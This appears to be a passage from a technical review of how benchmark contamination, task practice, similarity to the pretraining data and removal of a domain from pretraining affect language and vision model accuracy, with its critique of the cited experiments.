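Few developers would fine-tune a model on nothing but reworded test items, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, which works out to about 4 in 10,000 training texts. They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR stories. They also fine-tuned the same models on clean data and on data with verbatim copies. The table shows accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data.

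| Model and half of the test | Before | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Verbatim copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

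Compared with clean data, the reworded duplicates raised scores on the unseen stories by about 10 to 11 points in all three models. Olmo 3 gained nothing on those stories from verbatim copies, much as on MBPP, where copies had helped mainly with the copied items. Varied wording may make it harder for a model to rely on memory alone, but the evidence is mixed, since Qwen3.5 gained as much from verbatim copies as from reworded duplicates.

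The gains also depended on how long the models trained. After five passes instead of ten, Olmo 3 scored 56.5% on the unseen stories when trained with duplicates and 57.4% when trained on clean data. In a similar experiment in the first version of the paper, the gain on unseen stories was smaller for Olmo 3, and Qwen3 showed none.

The dose was high for one described as "realistic". With four duplicates for each of 125 stories, one training example in twenty was a reworded MuSR story, and the duplicates came at the end of training, when leaked items tend to have the most effect. The rate of 4 in 10,000 was estimated from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, while the search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates of MuSR. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with another figure from Spiesberger and colleagues, who report between tens and a hundred duplicates per MBPP problem in their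 whole dataset. A hundred in 350 million texts is about 3 in 10 million, more than a thousand times lower. This lower figure probably covers only the closest matches, but the gap is large enough to leave the natural rate very uncertain.

### How shallow the generalization is

The claim that these gains are shallow depends on the second tests, and none of the three supports it well. TrueDetective is so hard for Olmo 3 that its 28% score is close to random guessing. A model could become considerably better at weighing clues and still fail these puzzles, so an unchanged score is weak evidence about whether anything transferred. The school questions in ARC Challenge require factual knowledge that is unrelated to working out who lives in which house. Semantic duplicates also had not improved ZebraLogic scores, so there was no gain to transfer.

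HumanEval is the best match of the three because it also asks for short Python functions, and its result goes against the claim. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval by 11.7 points, more than on either half of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the duplicates were rich and varied enough to require some generalization. They also warn that the MBPP results are noisy, since accuracy differed by six points before fine-tuning between two halves that should have been equally hard. But if noise can explain the gain on HumanEval, it can also explain the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP.

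The comparison with merely similar texts is also weaker than it looks. For MuSR, even the closest texts in Olmo 3's data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, and inspection found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. The comparison therefore shows that training on murder mysteries improves accuracy on other murder mysteries more than training on unrelated text does. Training on new mysteries from the same generator, none of them duplicates of test items, would have been more informative. If that had also raised accuracy to 87%, duplication would not have contributed to the gain.

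There is reason to expect that result, since a model trained on a duplicate of a particular story did no better on that story than on the others. It apparently learned something common to all the stories, perhaps how the generator distributes motive, means and opportunity among the suspects. Some of what it learned also came from the teacher model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.6% on these mysteries and GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.0%. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 reached about 86% to 87% with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5 and 81% to 83% with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. These results look more like task exposure than soft contamination.

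The experiments also concern reasoning and programming, where two differently worded problems can have the same solution. It is not obvious what the equivalent would be in a shifted sentiment test. A tweet about a missing train has the same structure as the tweet about the bus, and so do thousands of others. For short opinions, a broad definition of semantic duplicates would include much of the domain, and soft contamination would be hard to distinguish from domain exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test a shift from one domain to another. Their results show that a model can improve on test items it has never seen by training on similar ones, but not how much of the robustness on tweets or film comments comes from this.

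### Giving every model the same practice

Models can also practise a test's task without training on the test's items or close equivalents. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's task in training. The most direct way is to include instructions with answers in the pretraining data, as the developers of Qwen and later versions of Olmo did. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data partly by how well trial models scored on benchmarks.

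Filtering for quality can also give a model more practice on the test's task. DCLM-baseline, the corpus from *DataComp-LM*, was selected partly by a filter that favours web pages resembling a popular set of instruction data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such "higher quality" corpora may raise scores partly because they contain more examples of the test's task. They do not regard any of this as cheating, but they worry that it makes models hard to compare, since one model may have had far more practice than another.

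They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of which had gone through a separate fine-tuning stage. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used for pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the scale at which models start to do better than guessing, α is the rate of improvement beyond that scale, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

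Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some of the older models had scored no better than guessing before the practice. On both tests, the newer models' lead shrank to a small difference that was no longer statistically significant.

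A lead that isn't statistically significant could still be real. In a related calculation, the estimated remaining effect of being newer was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and zero on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The data rule out a large remaining lead on MMLU but are compatible with a five-point lead on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also gave practice only to copies of the older models. These copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models did. A classifier given only accuracy and computation could tell newer models from the original older ones 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When the older models had been given practice, those figures fell to 52% and 53%, little better than chance.

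### Knowledge of the answer and knowledge of the format

Leaked test items might also explain why the newer models did better, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the form of the questions. MMLU lists four options, and the model must give the letter of the right one. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, the model's answer is usually the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this form. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Practice on other multiple-choice questions removed this lead.

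The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the evaluator made the opposite change, comparing the probabilities of the options instead of asking for a letter. Some of the lead should have remained if the models had memorized the answers or knew more, so they had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Avoiding contaminated tests does not remove this kind of advantage. In 2024, the website Hugging Face replaced the tests on its public leaderboard, partly because of contamination. Its staff considered MuSR safe because it was new, and GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, safe because access to its questions was restricted. Newer models scored higher on both tests, but the difference was at most 0.2 points after multiple-choice practice.

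Newer models kept part of their lead on other benchmarks. On Big Bench Hard, the lead fell by 40%, to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. On the hardest problems from MATH, it fell by a third. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it fell by only 19%, to 2.4 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that practice with four options had prepared the models poorly for ten. When they removed six wrong options from each question, the lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This fits their explanation, but 1.6 is not far from 2.4, and newer models may well have some advantage that this kind of practice does not provide.

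The newer models' lead on MMLU was arguably not real, because the test is supposed to measure knowledge and the lead came from the answer format. This is much less clear for GSM8K. Fine-tuning on six hundred thousand worked problems may teach a model to do arithmetic reasoning that it could not do before. If newer models had learned the same thing from similar problems during pretraining, their skill was genuine, and the fine-tuning only let the older models catch up. The results after equal practice show that a modest amount of task data can produce the advantage, but not how far the resulting skill extends.

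### Equal practice for shifted tests

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 tests, including SST-2 and ANLI. They fine-tuned every model on each test's own training examples and compared the tests' rankings of the models before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ over all pairs of tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, this means that two tests agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

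Much of the apparent variety in what models are good at may therefore reflect differences in what they practised during training, and the same could be true of some differences in robustness. A model that has labelled the sentiment of many kinds of text during training will probably lose less accuracy on tweets than one that has labelled only product reviews, even if neither has trained on the test items.

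But the method of Zhang and colleagues cannot be applied directly to shifted tests. Fine-tuning every model on labelled tweets would equalize their practice, but it would also make tweets in-distribution. The models need to practice the task on data from outside the test's domain. The MMLU experiments come closer to this, since their practice questions came from other tests.

T5-large was trained extensively to label sentiment, but only on Amazon reviews. For a comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, suitable practice would be labelled opinions from many sources other than Twitter, with "neutral" meaning the same thing throughout. If this broader practice closed most of the 18-point gap on the tweets, task exposure would probably explain that part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's advantage. Any remaining gap could still come from the tweets in GPT-3.5 Turbo's pretraining data, its size or a more general ability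 to understand unfamiliar text.

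## Whether closeness to the pretraining data predicts accuracy

If domain exposure helps a model, the model should do better on text that resembles its pretraining data, even if that data contains neither the test items nor examples of the task. Yauney, Reif and Mimno call this the similarity hypothesis in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023), and note that researchers often assumed it but had hardly tested it. The hypothesis predicts that a model will score higher on tests closer to its pretraining data and, within a test, will get the closer items right more often.

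### Measuring closeness

Researchers have tested the hypothesis with four main kinds of measure.

- **Divergence between word distributions.** Let Q(w) be the share of word w in the test and P(w) its share in the corpus. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) · log(Q(w) / P(w)), which is zero when the shares are identical. If "bus" makes up 1% of the test's words and 0.01% of the corpus, it adds 0.01 × log₂ 100, or about 0.07 bits.
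- **Highest cosine similarity.** An embedding model turns each text x into a vector e(x). The measure is the largest value of cos(e(x), e(d)) over all documents d in the corpus. A verbatim copy of the test item gives 1.
- **Perplexity.** For a text of n tokens, this is exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), where p is the model's own probability. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.
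- **Density.** This is (1/n) · Σ K_h(e(d), e(x)), summed over all n texts d in the corpus. The kernel K_h is largest when two vectors coincide and shrinks with distance, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth h.

One page about a late bus is enough to give the bus tweet a high cosine similarity, but a high density requires many such pages. Perplexity differs from the other measures because it depends on the model and doesn't require access to the corpus. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) treats low perplexity as a sign that the model has trained on similar text. But a model that generalizes well will also predict unfamiliar text well, and some familiar text is hard to predict. For example, RoBERTa still had a high loss on product reviews after training on nearly 25 million of them.

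### Comparing tests

Yauney and colleagues first varied the language of two tasks. One was to tell whether a Stack Exchange post came from the forum on bicycles or the one on theoretical computer science. The other was XNLI, a textual entailment test in many languages. They tested Pythia-6.9B, whose pretraining data, the Pile, is mostly English. The model was most accurate in English, which was also much closer to the Pile than the other languages were. As they translated more of each item, accuracy tended to fall steadily.

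This confirms the hypothesis for very large differences in closeness. But a model with little training in a language may fail to understand the question, so the result is weak evidence about how accuracy changes between English reviews and English tweets.

They then compared tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. Besides Pythia, they used T5 v1.1 XL, pretrained on C4, and Flan-T5 XL, a version further trained on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions. The table shows the rank correlation between closeness and accuracy when the models received no examples. The second column gives the sign we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

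| Measure | Predicted | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (word pairs) | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| Highest cosine similarity | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity of the input | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

Yauney and colleagues ran 30 such tests, with six measures and five combinations of model and prompt. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, one or two would probably look significant by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. No correlation met the new threshold of 0.0017.

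With only about 16 tasks, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.7 to pass that threshold. Flan-T5's −0.67 just missed it, and all its correlations in the table have the predicted sign. Flan-T5 was also the most accurate of the three models. A model that does poorly on every task has little variation in accuracy for closeness to explain, so the near-zero correlations for the other two models are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem.

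Comparing items within a task avoids differences in difficulty between tasks, though not between items. Yauney and colleagues found that the BIG-bench Lite items Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than those it got wrong. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, fine-tuned on GLUE, on items from five GLUE tasks, including the film comments in SST-2. Its accuracy did not correlate with an item's closeness to C4 or to the fine-tuning data.

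The measures were also inconsistent with each other. MAUVE, another measure in the study, compares two collections of text by the distributions of their embedding vectors. It used the same embedding model as cosine similarity, and both should be higher for tests closer to the pretraining data, yet their correlation across tasks was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Neither correlation was significant, but if anything the two measures tended to rank the tasks in opposite orders.

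### The same posts with a different question

A test can be close to the pretraining data and still be hard, as the forum posts show. Telling bicycle posts from computer science posts is easy because words like "brake" and "polynomial" identify the topic. Yauney and colleagues also had the model classify the same posts by whether people wrote them before or after noon. The text was almost exactly as close to the Pile as in the topic task, but accuracy was no better than chance.

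None of the four measures requires knowing the task, except perplexity when it is measured on the correct answer. They therefore describe only the inputs, P(X), whereas accuracy also depends on P(Y | X). The example shows that closeness is not sufficient for high accuracy. But a post about brakes probably contains almost no evidence of when someone wrote it, so the example does not show that closeness is unimportant for tasks a model can solve.

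### Three explanations for the missing correlation

Closeness may not matter much, the measures of it may be poor, or all the tests may be so close to the corpus that the remaining differences have little effect. Yauney and colleagues mention the last possibility and say they have not disproved the hypothesis.

A simple model shows why correlation cannot decide between these explanations. Suppose that accuracy on test t is

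a_t = a₀ + b · s_t − d_t,

where s_t is the test's true closeness to the corpus, d_t its difficulty, and b the effect of closeness. If closeness and difficulty are independent, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_d, the correlation between closeness and accuracy is

r = bσ_s / √(b²σ_s² + σ_d²).

Suppose that differences in difficulty spread the scores by 15 percentage points and differences in closeness by 3. Then r is about 0.20. If the measure of closeness has a correlation of only 0.5 with true closeness, the observed correlation drops to about 0.10, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 tests. The same correlation of 0.10 could result from a small b, from a large b with tests that are all about equally close to the pretraining data, or from a noisy measure.

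A strong correlation would not settle the matter either. Familiar subjects may be easier for reasons unrelated to the pretraining data, in which case closeness and difficulty are not independent. Estimating b requires keeping the test fixed and changing its closeness by changing the training data.

### Density near the test items

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) argue that closeness can explain a significant part of performance if measured well. They first checked their measure of closeness, called density, by changing the training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases of each of 1,000 MMLU test questions, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 other questions mixed with various combinations of the paraphrases and exact copies. Density rose around the leaked questions, and higher density reliably predicted higher accuracy. In their regression, an exact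 copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9. The measure therefore works, but in this experiment it detected contamination.

They then studied pretraining, using Pythia-6.9B and a deduplicated version of the Pile. They cut the corpus into about 3.5 billion overlapping segments of 50 words, a finer division than Yauney and colleagues used. For each test text, they estimated density from the 1,000 nearest segments.

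For segments taken from the Pile itself, perplexity fell clearly as density rose. For MMLU questions, density did not predict the perplexity of the question (p = 0.95), though the average distance to the nearest segments did. The perplexity of the correct answer fell slightly as density rose. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated density from random segments instead of the nearest ones, perplexity on Pile text rose weakly with density. They suggest that a text fairly close to many random texts is not very close to any particular text.

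These pretraining results concern perplexity, so they do not contradict the earlier finding about accuracy. A model can predict the words of a question better without being more likely to answer it correctly. The clear trend for Pile text may come partly from boilerplate such as licence notices, which has many near neighbours and is easy to predict. The results do support the view that how closeness is measured matters, since they changed with which neighbours counted and how the distances were combined.

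### How often the answer appears

Accuracy is much more strongly related to how often specific facts appear in the pretraining data than to general resemblance. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied factual questions such as which city Dante was born in. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in several pretraining corpora, then counted the documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer, here Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% for questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000.

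Counting the documents that mention both names only roughly measures how many give the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting both names still mattered, because for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mention only Dante or only Florence no longer predicted accuracy.

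Questions about obscure facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues reply that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they could see the relevant Wikipedia text, so their accuracy shows that these questions were no harder to read, without showing that the facts were as easy to recall.

Their retraining experiment is a better reply. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after removing every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell mainly on the questions with many documents.

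This is evidence that exposure affects accuracy when the documents contain the answer, as one that places Dante's birth in Florence does. A tweet about buses doesn't provide the answer to whether another tweet is negative. For sentiment, a closer equivalent would be a count of complaints marked as negative by a ":(" or a one-star rating.

Frequency also appears to affect tasks that a model could in principle solve by a general rule. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, a small model pretrained on the Pile, on arithmetic. They defined the performance gap as

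Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

The terms here are numbers such as 23 and 24, and even the rare ones appeared millions of times in the corpus. With two examples in the prompt, the model answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 points. For addition, it answered 88.2% correctly, with a gap of 16.8 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, eight examples raised accuracy to 99.6% and the gap disappeared.

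Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and the correlation could also arise because frequent numbers are easier to multiply by. Many of them are small or round, and multiplying by 10 or 20 is easier than multiplying by 23 or 87. The accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers also has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. It disappears when the model converts decades to years, as expected if the model had learned a general rule, but frequency may still have affected how it learned that rule.

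### Changing the corpus instead of the test

Two recent studies kept the tests fixed and varied the pretraining data, so differences in difficulty between tests don't affect the comparison. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web documents by how closely their vectors matched those of a test's training examples, then pretrained 7-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of the selected text. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the ten tests.

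| Documents chosen to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |

On all ten tests, the documents selected for that test gave the best score or tied for best. Copied test items do not appear to explain this. Removing documents that shared n-grams with the tests changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points, and even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the nearest example.

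So closeness does matter, but the experiment does not show which aspect of it matters. Documents that resemble TriviaQA may supply its facts, its subject matter or its question-and-answer format. Another result suggests that format contributes, so some of the benefit of similar text may be task exposure. Selecting documents that resemble generated mathematics problems raised the average over the ten tests from 56.0% to 60.4%, although none of the ten is mainly about mathematics. Selecting documents that resemble Wikipedia left the average at 55.9%.

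Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, used a much simpler measure, the cross-entropy between the word distributions of the test and the corpus:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) · log P(w) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P).

Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus H(Q), which depends only on the test, so for a fixed test the two measures rank corpora identically. The comparison used models trained from scratch on several open web corpora. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 65.9% after training on FineWeb-Edu, web text selected for its educational value, and 54.6% after training on C4. FineWeb-Edu was closer to the test, with a cross-entropy of 11.19 against 11.65. On HellaSwag, C4 was closer (11.04 against 11.20) and gave the better score, 41.3% against 40.2%.

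The reversal shows that FineWeb-Edu is not better for everything. But word overlap may still be a proxy for something else, since a corpus with more school science vocabulary probably also contains more school science facts. There were also fewer independent comparisons than the number of tests suggests, because there were only a few corpora and several of the tests had similar content.

In a later version of the paper, Chung and Kim therefore tested the measure by using it to select training documents. They kept the fifth of FineWeb-Edu whose words best matched seven tests and trained models on 70 billion tokens of it. A model with 3.3 billion parameters averaged 64.6% on the seven tests when trained on this text and 62.8% when trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. On four other tests, the averages were 45.6% and 44.9%. The measure failed to rank corpora correctly for tests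 of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

These experiments suggest that closeness probably has some effect. They are less informative about whether every test is already close to the corpus. Chung and Kim originally concluded that many standard tests are only weakly out-of-distribution, because each corpus contained about 99.9% of the words in the tests they examined and closer corpora gave better scores. However, a test can combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways, and even the closest corpus can be far from the test.

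The translated tests offer some support for the idea that English benchmarks differ too little in their closeness to the pretraining data to show how closeness affects accuracy. They covered a much wider range of closeness than the English tests in BIG-bench Lite, and accuracy fell with distance from the data. But they also kept the task fixed, which removed differences in difficulty, so the clearer result could come from the wider range, the fixed task, or both.

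## Experiments that remove a domain from pretraining

Pretraining the sentiment classifier again without tweets would show how much of its accuracy on tweets comes from seeing tweets during pretraining. None of the experiments below does exactly this, but several come close by comparing matched models trained with and without a domain. The clearest results are for images.

### Near-copies and whole domains in CLIP's training data

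In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether CLIP does so much better on sketches than models trained on ImageNet because its web data contains images very similar to the test sketches. They found that LAION, the collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that closely resembled LAION images, scoring up to 69% on duplicated sketches and 35% on those with no similar image.

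They then removed the close counterparts and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left CLIP's training data no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%. Very similar images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

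This procedure did not remove the whole sketch domain. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure could remove similar dog sketches from the training data but leave sketches of other animals and objects. The 2023 study acknowledges this and says that measuring true OOD performance would require a classifier that recognizes every image in the domain.

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of these labels. They kept only images that the classifiers identified with about 98% precision, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the tests. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the cleaned tests for CLIP models each trained on 57 million images.

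| Training data | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on natural images scored 22 points lower on renditions than the model trained on a random sample, although it did slightly better on natural images. The strict classifiers had also excluded many ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures consisting mainly of text, but adding only renditions, as in the mixed dataset, was enough to close the gap. The lower score was therefore due to the missing renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Without renditions in its training data, CLIP generalized to them about as well as ImageNet-trained models do.

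The two studies are compatible. The pruned 2023 data still contained at least 11 million renditions, and the 2024 experiment shows that 13 million are enough for high accuracy. CLIP needs training images of the same kind as the test images, but they don't have to be near-copies.

Models trained without renditions still generalized to them somewhat, since 17.8% accuracy is well above guessing. Part of this may come from classification errors, because even at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else. But there was also real transfer, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

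### Why text may behave differently

We can infer that text works the same way, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Removing a captioned sketch of a dog from CLIP's training data takes away both an example of the domain and something close to its label, while removing an unlabelled tweet takes away much less information about sentiment.

Tweets and product reviews also share most of their vocabulary, whereas line drawings have almost none of the texture of photographs. "Terrible" means much the same in a tweet as in a review, so a language model could learn a good deal about tweets from reviews.

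Text domains are harder to remove. News articles quote tweets, and forum users complain about buses in much the same words as Twitter users. If a developer removed every page from Twitter and accuracy on tweets hardly changed, the model might have generalized, or it might have trained on similar text from elsewhere. The 2023 CLIP experiment had the same ambiguity.

### Removing sources from a text corpus

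This problem affects an early set of experiments on text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and, for each group, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Pile without it. They fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and tested it on 27 others. The table shows some of the percentage changes in score relative to a model pretrained on the whole Pile.

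| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Other academic texts | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Social | 1% | +0.1 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing PubMed hurt performance on biomedical questions most, as expected if domain exposure matters. But removing the academic texts did not hurt performance on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the general web covers so many subjects that it still contains much of the relevant academic information. Removing a source therefore does not necessarily remove its domain from the pretraining data.

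The small effects are also unreliable. Each removed group was tested with only one model, and removing the social texts, about 1% of the data, raised the score on academic questions by 3.5%. It is hard to see why that would help, so changes of this size may be noise. Removing PubMed lowered the score on biomedical questions by only slightly more.

Tests of toxic language detection are closer to sentiment classification. Removing the social texts changed the average score on four such tests by only 0.1%, and removing books or OpenWeb, a collection of web pages, lowered it by 1.3% to 1.5%. But Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on labelled examples from the same datasets. The results show that fine-tuning on the right domain can largely make up for missing pretraining data, but they don't show how a model would do without either that fine-tuning or the pretraining data.

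### Removing a subject more thoroughly

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from an educational web corpus and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they removed whole documents that a classifier labelled as medical. In another, they replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. The second method also removes medical passages from documents about other subjects, such as an article on hydroponic farming that mentions outbreaks of salmonella.

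After training on multiple-choice questions from many fields, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology. Rathi and Radford also estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as the filtered models did. It needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest model with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth of that used to train the largest model with whole documents removed.

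The contrast shows how much a model can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A model could likewise learn a good deal about tweets from quotations, even if every tweet-only page were removed from its corpus. But the factor of 7,000 exaggerates the practical difference, because a model never trained to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities. The exam results are better evidence of lost ability, and they depend heavily on factual knowledge.

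A model can lack a domain's facts and still understand text about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained without one scientific topic lacked knowledge of it but answered questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Understanding the text is more relevant to sentiment, since the evidence for the label is usually in the tweet itself. However, the models had trained on other scientific writing, so the style of the passages was probably familiar.

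### How much the rest of the corpus contributes

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) measures how much of a skill comes from training examples of that skill and how much from everything else. Marosi and Antal filtered out documents containing Rust, a programming language, until only 3% of the Rust text remained, and pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining data. They compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered data when both predicted non-Rust text equally well.

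The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. Its completions of Rust functions compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Although it performed much worse, the filtered model had learned a substantial part of the skill with very little Rust, probably because other programming languages have similar structures.

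When training continued on the unfiltered corpus, the filtered model closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Eleven of twelve runs with smaller models that had trained without Rust, astronomy or Chinese documents closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain text otherwise needed. A filter that misses a few percent of a domain may therefore leave enough text to produce much of the ability it was supposed to remove.

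Marosi and Antal also trained small models on chess games, where they could remove a situation completely. They trained some models only on games without checks, which are attacks on the king that the player must answer. These models ranked the legal responses to check almost as well as models trained on all games did. Their top-ranked legal response was the move played in 65% to 68% of test games, compared with 68% to 71% for the other models.

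However, a model can learn to rank the legal moves without learning that a player must respond to a check. Another model had positions with a check in its input but was not trained on the replies to them. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. General chess skill carried over to these positions, but the rule requiring a response did not. Similarly, a model trained without tweets might recognize a complaint about a late bus but miss a convention particular to Twitter.

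For this chess skill, the contributions combine in a simple way. Let f be the fraction of the skill's training examples that remain, and let odds(f) be the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of one that leaves the king under attack. At equal general progress,

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 19, meaning it assigns 95% of this probability to the legal replies, and a model trained without any of the examples has odds of 1, or 50%. A model that keeps a tenth of the examples should have odds of 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8, or about 74%. The formula also worked well for a 7-billion-parameter model's recall of capital cities. For several other skills, it was inaccurate unless the researchers fitted extra parameters.

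The ratio odds(0)/odds(1) measures how far the rest of the corpus can replace the skill's own examples. For chess, the fitted ratio fell from about 13% early in training to about 1.4% later, so the models without examples fell further behind the fully trained models. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that the gap in medicine widened with scale. Better general training can thus make a missing domain easier to learn later without reducing the disadvantage of having left it out.

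### Pretraining on text from before 1931

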